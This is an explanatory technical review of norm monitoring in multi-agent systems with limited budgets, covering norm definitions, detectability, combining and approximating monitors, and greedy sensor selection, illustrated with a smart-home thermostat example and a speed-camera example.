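# Monitoring whether autonomous agents comply with norms when resources are limited

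## Norms, monitors and limited budgets

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, robots, people or firms that share an environment and decide for themselves what to do. Designers often coordinate these agents with norms, which are rules that require or forbid an action or a state of affairs under stated conditions. A norm monitor is the component that observes the agents and checks whether they have followed the norms. For example, speed cameras monitor drivers, and compliance software monitors a company's staff and programs.

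Observation requires money, computing time and human attention. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give the example of a long motorway, where installing equipment along the whole length would be too expensive. The monitor therefore covers only part of the traffic, and its designer has to choose which part and decide what to infer about the rest.

*Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys the subject across fields from sociology to database design and arranges it under four questions: what monitoring is and why it is done, what is monitored, who monitors, and how. Monitoring means finding out whether someone keeps a given set of norms, and a community has to do this before it can respond to a violation, for example with a fine. Some designs track the state of the environment, and others track the agents' actions. Official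 bodies monitor compliance with legal norms, peers monitor compliance with social norms, and agents mostly monitor their own compliance with moral norms. One central observer may do all the monitoring, or several monitors may pool their observations. Some designers allow for monitors that make mistakes, while others assume accurate monitors with a restricted view.

### The parts of a norm

Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, writes a norm as four items:

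⟨type, target, activation, expiry⟩

The type is O for an obligation or F for a prohibition. The target is the action that the norm obliges or forbids. The activation condition is a set of facts that must hold for the norm to start applying, and the expiry condition is a set of facts that must hold for it to stop. Either condition may instead be the constant ⊤, which is true in every state, or ⊥, which is true in none. When both conditions hold, the norm does not apply. Agents may do anything that no norm forbids. Each norm binds all agents, though Criado notes that adding a named addressee is a trivial change.

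An agent fulfils an obligation by performing the target action while the norm applies. If the norm expires first, the agent has violated it. An agent violates a prohibition by performing the target action while the norm applies, and fulfils it if the norm expires before the agent performs the action.

Criado's running example is a smart home in which somebody has already set the thermostat to the best temperature. It has three norms:

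- n1 = ⟨F, increase, ⊤, ⊥⟩: nobody may raise the thermostat.
- n2 = ⟨F, decrease, ⊤, ⊥⟩: nobody may lower it.
- n3 = ⟨F, open, air conditioner on, air conditioner off⟩: nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is running.

A single observation of someone turning up the thermostat proves a violation of n1. To prove that the household fulfilled n3, the monitor has to rule out every opening of the window while the air conditioner was on. For obligations, one observation proves fulfilment, while proving a violation requires showing that the required action never happened. A monitor with a partial view will therefore tend to have more trouble detecting broken obligations than broken prohibitions. Norms n1 and n2 never expire, so they never count as fulfilled, and the only definite verdict a monitor can reach on them is a violation.

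Papers define norms differently, which affects how many violations they count. Alechina and colleagues define norms over states of affairs, and an active norm lapses once an agent violates it, unless its activation condition holds again. A driver who passes the start of a speed-restricted stretch of road and then speeds at two separate points on it therefore commits one violation. Criado's norms stay in force until they expire, and each forbidden action counts as a violation.

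### Regimentation and enforcement

The owner of the smart home could do without a monitor for n3 by installing a lock that holds the window shut whenever the air conditioner runs. Making a violation impossible by design is called regimentation. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (2007), give the example of online shops, where customers cannot have goods delivered until they agree to pay by card. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves violations possible, detects them and responds with penalties or rewards.

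Enforcement takes further norms. In an example that Grossi and colleagues base on the Spanish transplant service, the original norm forbids the use of racial data in allocating organs. A check norm then obliges an inspecting authority to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm imposes a fine on a hospital that has used such data. For a set of norms S they write

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)),

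which means that the designer makes some of the norms unbreakable and has to supply checks and reactions for all the others. They expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the remainder.

Criado gives two reasons not to lock the window. People get frustrated with a window they cannot open, and the rule has exceptions, such as smoke in the kitchen, that no designer can foresee in full. Regimentation can also slow ordinary activity. Grossi and colleagues observe that a postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while the addressee unpacks and inspects the parcel, but then somebody would have to be at home for every delivery. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, complain that most existing systems of this kind constrain the agents and so severely limit their autonomy.

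Grossi and colleagues also argue that it can be useful for agents to be able to violate norms. A chess program that accepts only legal moves forces players to follow the rules. If a referee replaces the program, a player can make an illegal move to distract the opponent, but this is a weak reason to allow violations. Their better argument is that a clean record is evidence about a player only if that player could have cheated. A tournament could then use players' records to decide whom to admit.

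Their case for enforcement assumes that every violation will be caught, which is unrealistic on a limited budget. In human institutions, they say, a violation may go without any reaction, as when a driver speeds on a road where the police are not checking. They set this case aside for electronic institutions because the designer programs the enforcing agents and can expect them to catch and respond to every violation. But an enforcing program that follows its instructions perfectly can still miss most violations if it has no sensors where they happen, as is normal when the monitoring budget is limited.

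### Verdicts and accuracy

A monitor with a partial view needs three verdicts: violated, fulfilled and unknown. Criado lays down when each is due. The monitor reports a prohibition violated, or an obligation fulfilled, when it has established that the norm applied and has observed the target action. It reports an obligation violated, or a prohibition fulfilled, when the norm has expired, no target action appeared while it applied, and the sensors would have revealed the action had anyone performed it. Everything else is unknown. Suppose the smart home has a sensor on the window and none on the air conditioner, and somebody opens the window. That may or may not be a violation of n3, and the monitor has no means of telling, so the verdict is unknown. (A detectable norm is one that the chosen sensors are able to settle.)

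A monitor with a partial view can sometimes detect violations without ever being able to confirm compliance. Alechina and colleagues describe a speed camera on a stretch of road where the norm requires 60 miles per hour and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only distinguish speeds above 70 from the rest, so it identifies a car at 80 as a definite violation. It can never establish that a driver complied, because it cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70.

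A sound monitor never reports a violation or a fulfilment that did not occur. Criado proves that her monitor is sound, assuming that it starts with complete knowledge of the initial state and that its observations, however incomplete, are accurate. The proof would not hold if a faulty sensor registered a closed window as open. A monitor that always returns "unknown" is also sound, so judging a monitor also requires counts, such as those in the following table, which uses invented figures for 1,000 occasions on which a norm applied to an agent.

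| | Reported violated | Reported fulfilled | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 30 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| Compliant cases | 19 | 751 | 180 | 950 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of actual violations that the monitor reports, here 30 of 50 (60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it reports as violations, here 19 of 950 (2%). Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, here 30 of 49 (about 61%).

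Although the false-alarm rate is only 2%, roughly four in ten of these reports accuse an agent that complied, because compliant cases outnumber violations nineteen to one. If only 5 of the 1,000 cases were violations and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the monitor would report 3 real violations and about 20 false ones, and its precision would drop to 13%. Scoring the monitor only on the cases where it gave a definite verdict would raise its detection rate to 94% (30 of 32 violations), because that leaves out the 18 violations it could not decide. In a sound monitor, the cells holding 19 and 2 would both be zero. Its precision would be 100%, but its detection rate could still be 60% or even 6%.

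Criado's own experiments use a different score, the percentage of violations and fulfilments, taken together, that the monitor detects. Where fulfilments are much more common than violations, a monitor can score well and still miss many violations.

### Four budgets

The budget limits the resources the monitor may use, and it comes in four kinds. Criado studies the sensing budget. She assigns each sensor package a single cost, which can cover installation, maintenance and processing the package's data.

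Computation is the next limit. Criado's monitor checks every norm at each time step, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of norms multiplied by the number of relevant facts or possible actions, whichever is larger. Some norms are much harder to check than the ones this monitor handles. *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, includes verifiability among the problems of implementing norms. Dastani and colleagues, drawing on related work by the same group, note that a monitor may be unable to check a norm even when every relevant fact is observable, because the check takes too much computation.

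When there are several monitors, each may have too little information to reach a verdict alone. They then have to exchange observations, which uses bandwidth and requires coordination.

The last budget is human attention. In the table above, someone has to read 49 reports to find 30 violations, and may want to look into some of the 198 unknowns as well. Complaints take even more attention. An institution can let agents denounce one another instead of watching them directly, but Grossi and colleagues point out that it must then verify each accusation, which requires something like a tribunal. Agents may also want a reward for the effort of watching. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) describes a scheme that pays them from the fees for using the system's services.

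Using less of one resource tends to require more of another. A monitor with few sensors can infer some of what it missed, but this takes more computation. Reporting on weaker evidence raises the detection rate but also sends more false alarms to the people who read the reports.

"Limited resources" has a second meaning, that the monitored agent itself runs short. Suppose a household robot must close the window by ten o'clock, but its battery dies at half past nine. A monitor with a perfect view would record a violation, but better monitoring can't settle whether it makes sense to penalise an agent that was unable to comply. Criado's papers use "resource" in a third sense, to mean the sensor package itself.

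### From full observation to partial observation

Most of the practical proposals for enforcing norms that Criado reviews, published between 2004 and 2013, assumed that monitors had unlimited resources for observing agents and their environment. This was reasonable for some systems of that time. AMELI, a software platform from 2004, paired every agent with a "governor" program that let only permitted actions through. When all actions already pass through the platform, recording them takes few resources. Homes, roads and computer networks under attack have no such complete record. Alechina and colleagues noted in 2014 that earlier work had mostly assumed unlimited monitoring resources without saying so.

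Researchers on normative multi-agent systems began to drop the assumption that monitors see everything in about 2013, when Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout studied how to combine monitors with partial views until together they could detect every violation of a given set of norms. A year later, Alechina and colleagues kept the monitor and replaced the norm with the closest approximation that the monitor could check. Criado objects that extra monitors may be unaffordable, and that nobody can rewrite a law or a contract to suit the available sensors. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, kept the norms and sensors unchanged and reconstructed the actions that the monitor had missed, which significantly increased the number of violations it detected. In 2016 the same pair used predictions of the agents' next actions to decide which agents to watch, and Criado's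 2018 paper examined which sensor packages to buy with a fixed budget.

Run-time verification, the neighbouring field that checks running software against formal specifications, began working on the problem slightly earlier. Papers from 2012 handled gaps in a program's log by adding a third truth value or by assigning probabilities to the events that might be missing. Implementation of norm monitors has lagged behind the theory. In 2018, Dastani and colleagues found that most architectures for normative multi-agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract facility and that designers had seldom implemented one.

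## Deciding which norms can be checked

The builder of a monitor starts by comparing each norm with what the available sensors reveal. Criado describes a sensor package by three items:

⟨actions, facts, cost⟩

The package registers each listed action whenever anyone performs it, and it senses whether each listed fact is true. The smart home has two packages on offer:

- r1, for the air conditioner, costs 5. It registers anyone switching the air conditioner on or off or adjusting the thermostat. It senses whether the air conditioner is running and whether somebody has moved the thermostat above or below its original setting.
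- r2, for the window, costs 1. It registers anyone opening or closing the window, and senses whether the window is open.

The monitor can also deduce facts that no sensor reads. Criado gives every action preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. In the smart home nobody can raise the thermostat unless the air conditioner is running. A monitor that registers somebody raising it can therefore conclude that the air conditioner was on at that moment. The full set of facts that a package r makes discernible is

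dis(r) = lit(facts of r) ∪ pre(a) ∪ post(a), for every action a that r registers,

where lit(…) contains each sensed fact and its negation. A sensor reveals a fact whichever way it turns out, while an action reveals only the particular conditions attached to it.

### Three grades of detectability

Criado's test takes a norm and a set of packages and returns one of three grades:

- **Perfectly detectable:** the packages register the target action and sense every fact in the activation and expiry conditions.
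- **Partially detectable:** the packages register the target action, but the monitor has to deduce at least one of the facts in the conditions from the actions it observes.
- **Non-detectable:** every other case.

A condition that is always true or never true needs no sensor. The smart home's three norms come out as follows.

| Norm | r2 alone (cost 1) | r1 alone (cost 5) | r1 and r2 (cost 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
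| n1: do not raise the thermostat | non-detectable | perfectly detectable | perfectly detectable |
| n2: do not lower the thermostat | non-detectable | perfectly detectable | perfectly detectable |
| n3: do not open the window while the air conditioner is on | non-detectable | non-detectable | perfectly detectable |

Checking norm n3 requires both packages because r1 does not register the window opening and r2 does not reveal whether the air conditioner is on. In Criado's example, a household member switches on the air conditioner, raises the thermostat and then opens the window, committing two violations. With r2 alone the monitor detects neither, and with r1 alone it detects only the first. The owner's budget of 5 does not cover both packages.

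None of these norms is partially detectable, but n3 would be if the air conditioner also had a wall switch and the owner replaced r1 with a cheap receiver that registers only the on and off buttons of the remote control. When somebody presses "on", the monitor can deduce that the air conditioner has started, but it cannot rely on this for long because somebody may then use the wall switch, which the receiver does not cover. With the receiver and r2, the monitor will detect a violation of n3 if the window opens soon after the button press, but may miss one if it opens later.

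The same test applies to norms about states of affairs, such as a rule that the window must not be open while the air conditioner runs. For these norms, the packages have to sense the forbidden or required fact, or at least make it discernible.

The grades are only a guide, because the test can be too strict or too generous. If the receiver registered only thermostat adjustments, it could never show that the air conditioner is off, which is n3's expiry condition, so n3 would be non-detectable by Criado's definition. Yet if somebody raised the thermostat and opened the window at the next time step, her monitor's rules for updating its records would still yield a violation. Conversely, an obligation that never expires can be detectable, but nobody can violate it because there is always time left to comply. A builder who wants to detect neglected duties has to give each obligation a deadline,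 because no sensor can make up for a missing one.

### Violations that show up later

Criado's test requires the monitor to detect the target action itself. A monitor with a model of how the system behaves can sometimes check a norm without detecting the action. Researchers in runtime verification study whether observation can determine if a given property holds, which they call monitorability.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, bases the three verdicts on what an observer can infer. A definite verdict requires every execution of the model that fits the observations so far to agree on it. Bollig's examples concern an error that the observer cannot see:

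- In one system, a visible signal always appears two steps after the error and never appears otherwise. The observer detects every error, slightly late.
- In another, the error has no visible effect. Executions with and without it look the same, so no monitor with this view could ever detect it.
- In a third, the signal follows every error, but the delay has no upper limit. The monitor will detect every error eventually, and nobody can say by when.

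The requirement that the first and third systems meet, and the second does not, is

G(e → F K P e),

which reads: at every point (G), if the error e occurs, then eventually (F) the observer knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P). An algorithm can check this against the model before anyone installs the monitor. A builder who has to stop or repair something quickly should ask for more, namely a fixed number of steps within which the observer will know. Only the first of these three systems offers that.

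In the smart home, suppose an open window always drives the air conditioner to full power within ten minutes and nothing else does. A power meter could then replace the window sensor, but the monitor's verdicts would only be as reliable as that assumption. If a heatwave also drives the air conditioner to full power, the monitor will report violations by people who never touched the window. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) applies the same approach, using assumptions about the system, to properties that involve timing.

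Researchers have not settled on one definition of monitorability. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, construct a logic for stating and comparing three of the leading definitions. The logic also covers noise in the channel between the system and the monitor, which may lose, reorder, alter or repeat observations. In practice, messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and gaps in the telemetry of unmanned aircraft have produced spurious readings that engineers had to correct for by hand.

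Which faults matter depends on the norm. For n1, the order of events is irrelevant, because one thermostat increase is a violation wherever it falls in the record. But the monitor can miss that violation if a message is lost, or report one that did not happen if a message is corrupted. Order matters for n3. If somebody switches off the air conditioner and then opens the window, but the two messages arrive in the opposite order, the monitor will report a false violation. This could easily happen if r1 and r2 send their data over separate connections. Repetition is the least harmful of the four faults. Alechina and colleagues prove that duplicating states in a record never removes a violation of the kind of norm they consider, although a monitor that counts violations might count one twice.

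### Adding monitors

One remedy for a norm that fails the test is to combine monitors until they can check it. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when this succeeds. They treat a monitor as a function m. Given a run r, which is a complete course of events in the system, m(r) is the set of runs that the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) breaks the norm. Two monitors together rule out whatever either of them rules out:

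(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

The smallest example has two facts, and the norm requires exactly one of them to hold. For instance, exactly one of two pumps should be running. There are four possible runs: both pumps run, only the first, only the second, or neither. A monitor on the first pump detects whether that pump is running but not whether the second is, so it can never establish a violation on its own. The same is true of a monitor on the second pump. Together, the two monitors classify all four runs correctly, because each pair of readings fits only one run.

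In another example, two cars approach a bottleneck in the road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be in the bottleneck together. Three monitors each check for one situation: the car from the left enters while the other car is still waiting, while the other car is already in the bottleneck, or at the same moment as the other car. No single monitor detects every violation, but the three together do, because every violation begins in one of these ways.

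A combination of monitors can check a norm exactly when, for every pattern of answers the monitors can give, the runs that produce it either all violate the norm or all comply with it. Bulling and colleagues prove that checking this condition for a given combination is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether some selection from a stock of monitors meets it. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the input, which here includes a model of the whole system. The task is as hard as standard model checking, in which an algorithm checks a system model against a logical formula.

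Bulling and colleagues left costs to future work, so their method can find a sufficient combination of monitors but does not look for the cheapest one. Their results also assume that monitors never rule out what really happened, an assumption that a faulty camera can break. If one monitor wrongly excludes the true run, the intersection excludes it too, and adding more monitors by intersection cannot bring it back.

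### Replacing the norm

Alechina and colleagues keep the sensors fixed and change the norm. They begin with the yes-or-no tests that the monitor can run on the current state, such as whether a car is going faster than 70 miles per hour. Two states are indistinguishable if every test gives the same result in both. Two runs are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step.

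A replacement norm n′ counts as an approximation of the original norm n if the monitor can always decide whether an agent has violated it and if every run that violates n′ also violates n:

Viol(n′) ⊆ Viol(n)

The approximation is optimal if every other approximation n″ catches the same violations or fewer:

Viol(n″) ⊆ Viol(n′)

This definition allows missed violations but not false accusations, because Alechina and colleagues wanted to ensure that no agent is punished unfairly. Both conditions must hold in every system that fits the known background facts, not only the current one. Otherwise the replacement norm might depend on a coincidence. For example, if every driver currently passed a petrol station just before the restricted stretch of road, a norm that took effect at the petrol station would work only until a new slip road let drivers bypass it.

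To construct the optimal approximation, they narrow or widen each part of the norm. For a formula φ, let φ⁻ describe the states in which the monitor's answers guarantee φ, and let φ⁺ describe those in which the answers leave φ possible. With c for the activation condition and d for the deadline, the rules are

- prohibition: (c, P(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)
- obligation: (c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)

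The new prohibition takes effect only when the activation condition certainly holds. It forbids only what is certainly forbidden, and it lapses as soon as the deadline may have arrived.

On the road with a limit of 60, the speed camera can confirm speeding only when a car is going above 70. The replacement norm therefore forbids only speeds above 70, and allows speeds between 60 and 70 that the original norm forbids.

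| Speed | Original norm | Camera's reading | Replacement norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | obeyed | 70 or less | obeyed |
| 70 | violated | 70 or less | obeyed |
| 80 | violated | above 70 | violated |

The replacement misses every driver at 70. If, say, 70 drivers in 100 travel at 60, 25 at 70 and 5 at 80, then 30 of them break the original norm and the monitor reports 5, a detection rate of about 17%. It makes no false accusations. When the designer writes the same rule as an obligation to travel at 60, the construction yields an obligation to travel at 60 or 70. (The paper prints the formula for speeds above 70 here, which looks like a misprint, because its own definition gives the other one.)

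The replacement norm does not increase the number of violations detected. A monitor with three verdicts already reports the drivers at 80 under the original limit. The same is true of any run that violates the replacement, because every run that looks the same to the monitor also violates it, and all of these runs violate the original too. With the replacement, the designer knows exactly which rule the monitor can enforce and can judge whether it is close enough to the intended one. Alechina and colleagues add that agents need the same information to decide rationally whether to comply. But a driver who learns that the effective limit is 70 has less reason to drive at 60.

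Sometimes the best approximation is useless. If the smart home has only r2, the monitor can never be certain that the air conditioner is on, so the approximation of n3 has an activation condition that is never met. The owner could instead forbid opening the window at any time, which r2 can check. That rule is not an approximation in the sense above, because it penalises people who open the window while the air conditioner is off.

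Computing the optimal approximation can be slow because the construction goes through every combination of answers. With k questions there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a thousand for 10 questions and over a billion for 30. Alechina and colleagues show that a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist, since the task is at least as hard as interpolation. Interpolation takes a logically valid statement "φ implies ψ" and finds a formula χ, using only the vocabulary that φ and ψ share, such that φ implies χ and χ implies ψ. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some of these formulas χ are exponentially long, so even writing them down takes exponential time. The designer only has to compute the approximation once, before the system runs, and this is manageable with a handful of questions per norm.

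### When the rules are fixed

Criado objects that laws and contracts are not open to change. A police force that owns the camera in the example has no authority to raise the limit to 70. It could still use the approximation internally to describe which drivers it will be able to prosecute, while the legal limit stays at 60.

Those who write the rules as well as monitor them, such as the owner of a building or an online platform, can therefore replace a norm in the full sense. The parties to a contract can also do this until they sign, so they would benefit from running the detectability test on the draft. Combining monitors does not change the rules, but it requires an affordable sensor that can observe the missing facts, and the observations must reach one place in a reliable order. Someone who can neither replace the norm nor combine monitors has to keep the norm and accept frequent "unknown"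 verdicts, though the monitor may be able to resolve some of them by inferring actions it did not see.

Designers who are free to change the rules can also derive them from records of behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines the task as finding a conditional norm that agents obey in every recorded run labelled good and violate in every run labelled bad. The norm may use only facts from a fixed list. If the designer limits this list to facts that the sensors reveal, the monitor can check any resulting norm, but a suitable norm may not exist. For example, the camera gives identical readings for a car at 60 and a car at 70, so no rule based on those readings can separate a good run with the first car from a bad run with the second. A norm fitted to past runs also lacks the guarantee of an optimal approximation, so it may penalise agents in new situations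 for behaviour the designer has no objection to.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor that monitors agents while the system runs, evaluates their behaviour against the current norms and the system's overall objectives, and decides which norms to change. Gaps in monitoring could mislead such a supervisor. With the camera above, it would detect only 5 of the 30 speeding drivers in every 100. If it counted the undecided cases as compliant and accidents remained frequent, it might conclude that drivers respect the limit of 60 and that the limit is too high. It would then lower the limit, when the actual problem was the 25 drivers travelling at 70 without being caught.

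## Choosing sensors within a fixed budget

A builder who has to keep the norms as they are can still choose which sensor packages to buy. Criado writes the choice as

max v(S) subject to cost(S) ≤ b,

where S is a selection from the packages on offer, b is the budget and v(S) is the value of the selection for monitoring. Ideally, v(S) would be the number of violations and fulfilments that the packages will reveal, but this depends on what the agents go on to do. Criado therefore estimates the value from the norms alone.

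### Coverage

Her estimate uses coverage, which is the fraction of a norm's elements that the selected packages reveal. The elements are the target action and each fact in the activation and expiry conditions:

cover(S, n) = (elements of n that S reveals) / (all elements of n)

The packages have to register the target action itself. For the conditions it is enough that the facts are discernible. Conditions that are always true or never true do not count as elements. The value of a selection is its coverage added up over all norms:

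v(S) = Σ cover(S, n)

In the smart home, norms n1 and n2 each have one element, the forbidden thermostat adjustment. Norm n3 has three elements: somebody opening the window, the air conditioner being on, and the air conditioner being off.

| Selection | n1 | n2 | n3 | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 (window) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| r1 (air conditioner) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 5 |
| r1 and r2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9/3 | 6 |

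The owner has a budget of 5, so the best affordable choice is r1.

### Why exact selection is hard

With two packages, the owner can compare every selection by hand. Each additional package doubles the number of selections, so 20 packages allow about a million and 50 allow more than a thousand trillion. Criado notes that the problem belongs to an NP-hard family, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

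Choosing packages is NP-hard even in the simple case where they all cost the same and every norm is an unconditional prohibition. The builder then has to pick a fixed number of packages that together register as many of the forbidden actions as possible, which is known as the maximum coverage problem.

Exact answers are still possible for a small building or a single machine, because a computer can check a million selections quickly. For somewhat larger problems, a method called branch and bound discards whole groups of selections once it is clear that none can beat the best one found so far.

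### Two greedy passes

For larger problems Criado relies on a property of coverage called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A package s adds at least as much value to a small selection A as to any larger selection B that contains A:

v(A ∪ {s}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {s}) − v(B)

For example, suppose the shop also sells the remote-control receiver, at a price of 1. On its own, it reveals two of n3's three elements and is worth 2/3, but it is worth nothing to an owner who already has r1, because r1 reveals the same facts. Coverage always behaves this way because each element counts once, however many packages reveal it.

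Criado selects packages with CELF, a 2007 algorithm for detecting outbreaks in networks. It builds two selections and keeps the more valuable one:

1. The first pass ignores cost. It repeatedly adds the package that raises the value most, among those that still fit the budget.
2. The second pass repeatedly adds the package with the largest gain in value per unit of cost, again among those that still fit.

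With the receiver on sale and a budget of 5, the algorithm spends the whole budget on r1 in the first pass. In the second pass, the value per unit of cost is 0.67 for the receiver, 0.53 for r1 and 0.33 for r2. The algorithm buys the receiver, can no longer afford r1, and adds r2. This selection is worth 1, less than the 8/3 from the first pass, so the algorithm's final choice is r1.

Either pass can fail badly on its own. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for the second pass, which chooses by gain per unit of cost. Scaled to a budget of 100, the example has one package worth 100 at a price of 100 and another worth 2 at a price of 1. The second pass buys the cheaper package, can no longer afford the other, and ends with 2% of the possible value. The first pass, which chooses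 by gain alone, fails when it spends the whole budget on one package worth 2 and the same money would have bought a hundred packages worth 1 each.

Anyone implementing the algorithm from Criado's paper should follow the text rather than the pseudocode, which contains two errors. First, it uses "argmin", which would select the package with the lowest value. In the original smart home, both passes would then buy r2 first and leave too little budget for r1. Second, the second pass divides the total value of the enlarged selection by the package's cost, when it should divide only the gain. If the selection so far is worth 8, a package that costs 1 and adds nothing would score 8, while one that costs 4 and adds 4 would score 3, so with argmin corrected, the algorithm would buy the useless package.

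Diminishing returns also save computation. A package's gain can only fall as the selection grows, so a gain computed earlier is an upper limit on the current one. The program recomputes the gain of the leading package. If this is still higher than the old gains of all the others, the program can select that package without recomputing anything else.

### How close the result is to the best selection

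Criado cites a proof that the sensors CELF chooses always have at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the value of the best possible set within the budget. CELF usually does much better in practice. In Criado's small simulations, the sensors it chose detected 83–89% as many violations and fulfilments as the best possible set.

Mathematicians have since improved the bound. Most of their work concerns a variant of CELF that replaces the first pass with the single most valuable package. Guarantees for this variant also hold for CELF, because CELF's first pass begins by buying that package. Tang and colleagues proved a guarantee of 0.405, and later work raised it to 0.427. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021) showed in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* that no guarantee for the variant could exceed 0.42945.

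In *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) closed the gap, putting the exact guarantee at about 0.42944 for both the variant and CELF. Their proof of the guarantee relies partly on a computer search, but the examples showing that it cannot be higher can be checked by hand. These examples use the same kind of value function as Criado's coverage, so a better guarantee for norm monitoring would require a different algorithm.

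In the worst cases, the best selection contains two large packages, each costing about 46% of the budget, and one small one. Many cheap packages are also available, each revealing a small part of the same information at a slightly better price. The algorithm buys so many of these that it can no longer fit either large package into the budget. This cannot happen when every package is cheap relative to the budget. If none costs more than a fraction δ of the budget, the second pass alone guarantees at least 1 − e^(−(1−δ)) of the best selection's value, which is 0.59 for δ = 0.1 and 0.53 for δ = 0.25. Builders with a few expensive packages are at greater risk of a poor selection, but they can often check every possible one.

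Two other methods have better guarantees:

- Greedy+Max, from *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019), follows the second pass and at every step also tries adding the single best package that fits. It keeps the best selection found along the way and guarantees half the optimum.
- Trying every pair of packages as a starting point and completing each greedily guarantees 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. No fast algorithm can guarantee more. Feldman, Nutov and Shoham (2020), in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, show how to do this in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of packages.

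A builder buys fixed sensors once, before the monitor starts, so the extra computing time is unlikely to matter.

It is also possible to check how good a particular selection is without knowing the best one. For any selection S, an inequality that Tang and colleagues use in their proof gives

best value ≤ v(S) + b × (highest gain per unit of cost that any remaining package offers).

In the smart home with the receiver on sale, suppose S contains only the receiver, which is worth 2/3. Package r1 then has the highest gain per unit of cost, adding 2 for a price of 5. The best value is therefore at most 2/3 + 5 × 2/5 = 8/3. Since r1 alone reaches 8/3, no affordable selection beats it. Tang and colleagues derive a refined bound of this kind. In their tests on viral marketing, it typically showed that the greedy result was much closer to the optimum than the factor of 0.405 guarantees, and it made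 branch and bound much faster.

### High coverage without detection

All of these guarantees concern coverage, but a selection can have high coverage without being able to check many norms. The window package r2 scores 1/3 although it makes no norm detectable. The score of 8/3 for r1 includes 2/3 from n3, which r1 cannot check.

If the owner counts detectable norms instead, buying r2 first adds 0 to the count, but buying it after r1 adds 1, because the two packages together make n3 detectable. The count therefore has increasing returns, since the last missing sensor for a norm adds more than the earlier ones. The proofs for the greedy algorithms assume diminishing returns, so they do not apply to this count.

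The difference can be extreme, as in a building with ten rooms, each with its own air conditioner, window and version of n3. Each sensor costs 1, and the budget is 10. A sensor on a room's air conditioner reveals two of the three elements of that room's norm, and a sensor on the room's window reveals the third.

| Purchase | Coverage | Detectable norms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten air-conditioner sensors | 6.67 | 0 |
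| Both sensors in five rooms | 5 | 5 |

The first purchase has the highest coverage the budget allows, so even a perfect optimiser would choose it. With those sensors, the monitor could determine exactly when each rule applied but would never detect a violation.

Criado's simulations suggest that such extremes are unusual, at least with randomly generated norms. In the larger scenarios, with 10 to 50 packages, she compared selecting packages by coverage with buying the cheapest first. When the budget was 20% of the price of all packages, her method made 44% of norms at least partially detectable, compared with 39% for the cheapest packages. At 80% of the total price, the figures were 94% and 91%. The gap may be small partly because her prices tended to rise with the number of actions and facts in a package. Careful selection should matter more where prices bear little relation to what a package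 reveals.

A builder should run the detectability test on the selected packages before buying them. If many norms are each missing just one element, it may be worth dropping some norms entirely to complete coverage of the others.

### Starting from complete sets of monitors

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi (2017), in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, give every norm a penalty that represents the harm a violation does to society. This penalty counts toward the value of a selection of monitors only if the selection can check the whole norm. Their algorithms begin by listing, for each norm, every set of monitors that can check it.

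Krzisch (2018), in *Bounded Monitor-Placement in Normative Environments*, illustrates this with two towns, A and B, joined by a road. One norm forbids driving from A to B while drunk, the other forbids driving from B to A while drunk, and each carries a penalty of 10. Five monitors are available:

| Monitor | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | the agent is in A | 4 |
| m2 | the agent is in B | 4 |
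| m3 | the agent is drunk | 3 |
| m4 | the agent is in A and drunk | 6 |
| m5 | the agent is in B and drunk | 6 |

Either m4 or the pair m1 and m3 can check the norm for drivers leaving A. Either m5 or the pair m2 and m3 can check the norm for drivers leaving B. If the builder chooses for each norm separately, the cheapest options are m4 for the first and m5 for the second, which together cost 12. With a budget of 11, the builder can still check both norms by buying m1, m2 and m3, because m3 helps check both.

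Krzisch and colleagues propose two greedy heuristics. Norm Independence takes the norms in order of penalty and buys the cheapest set of monitors for each. Add and Update treats monitors it has already bought as free, and at each step chooses the norm with the highest penalty per unit of remaining cost.

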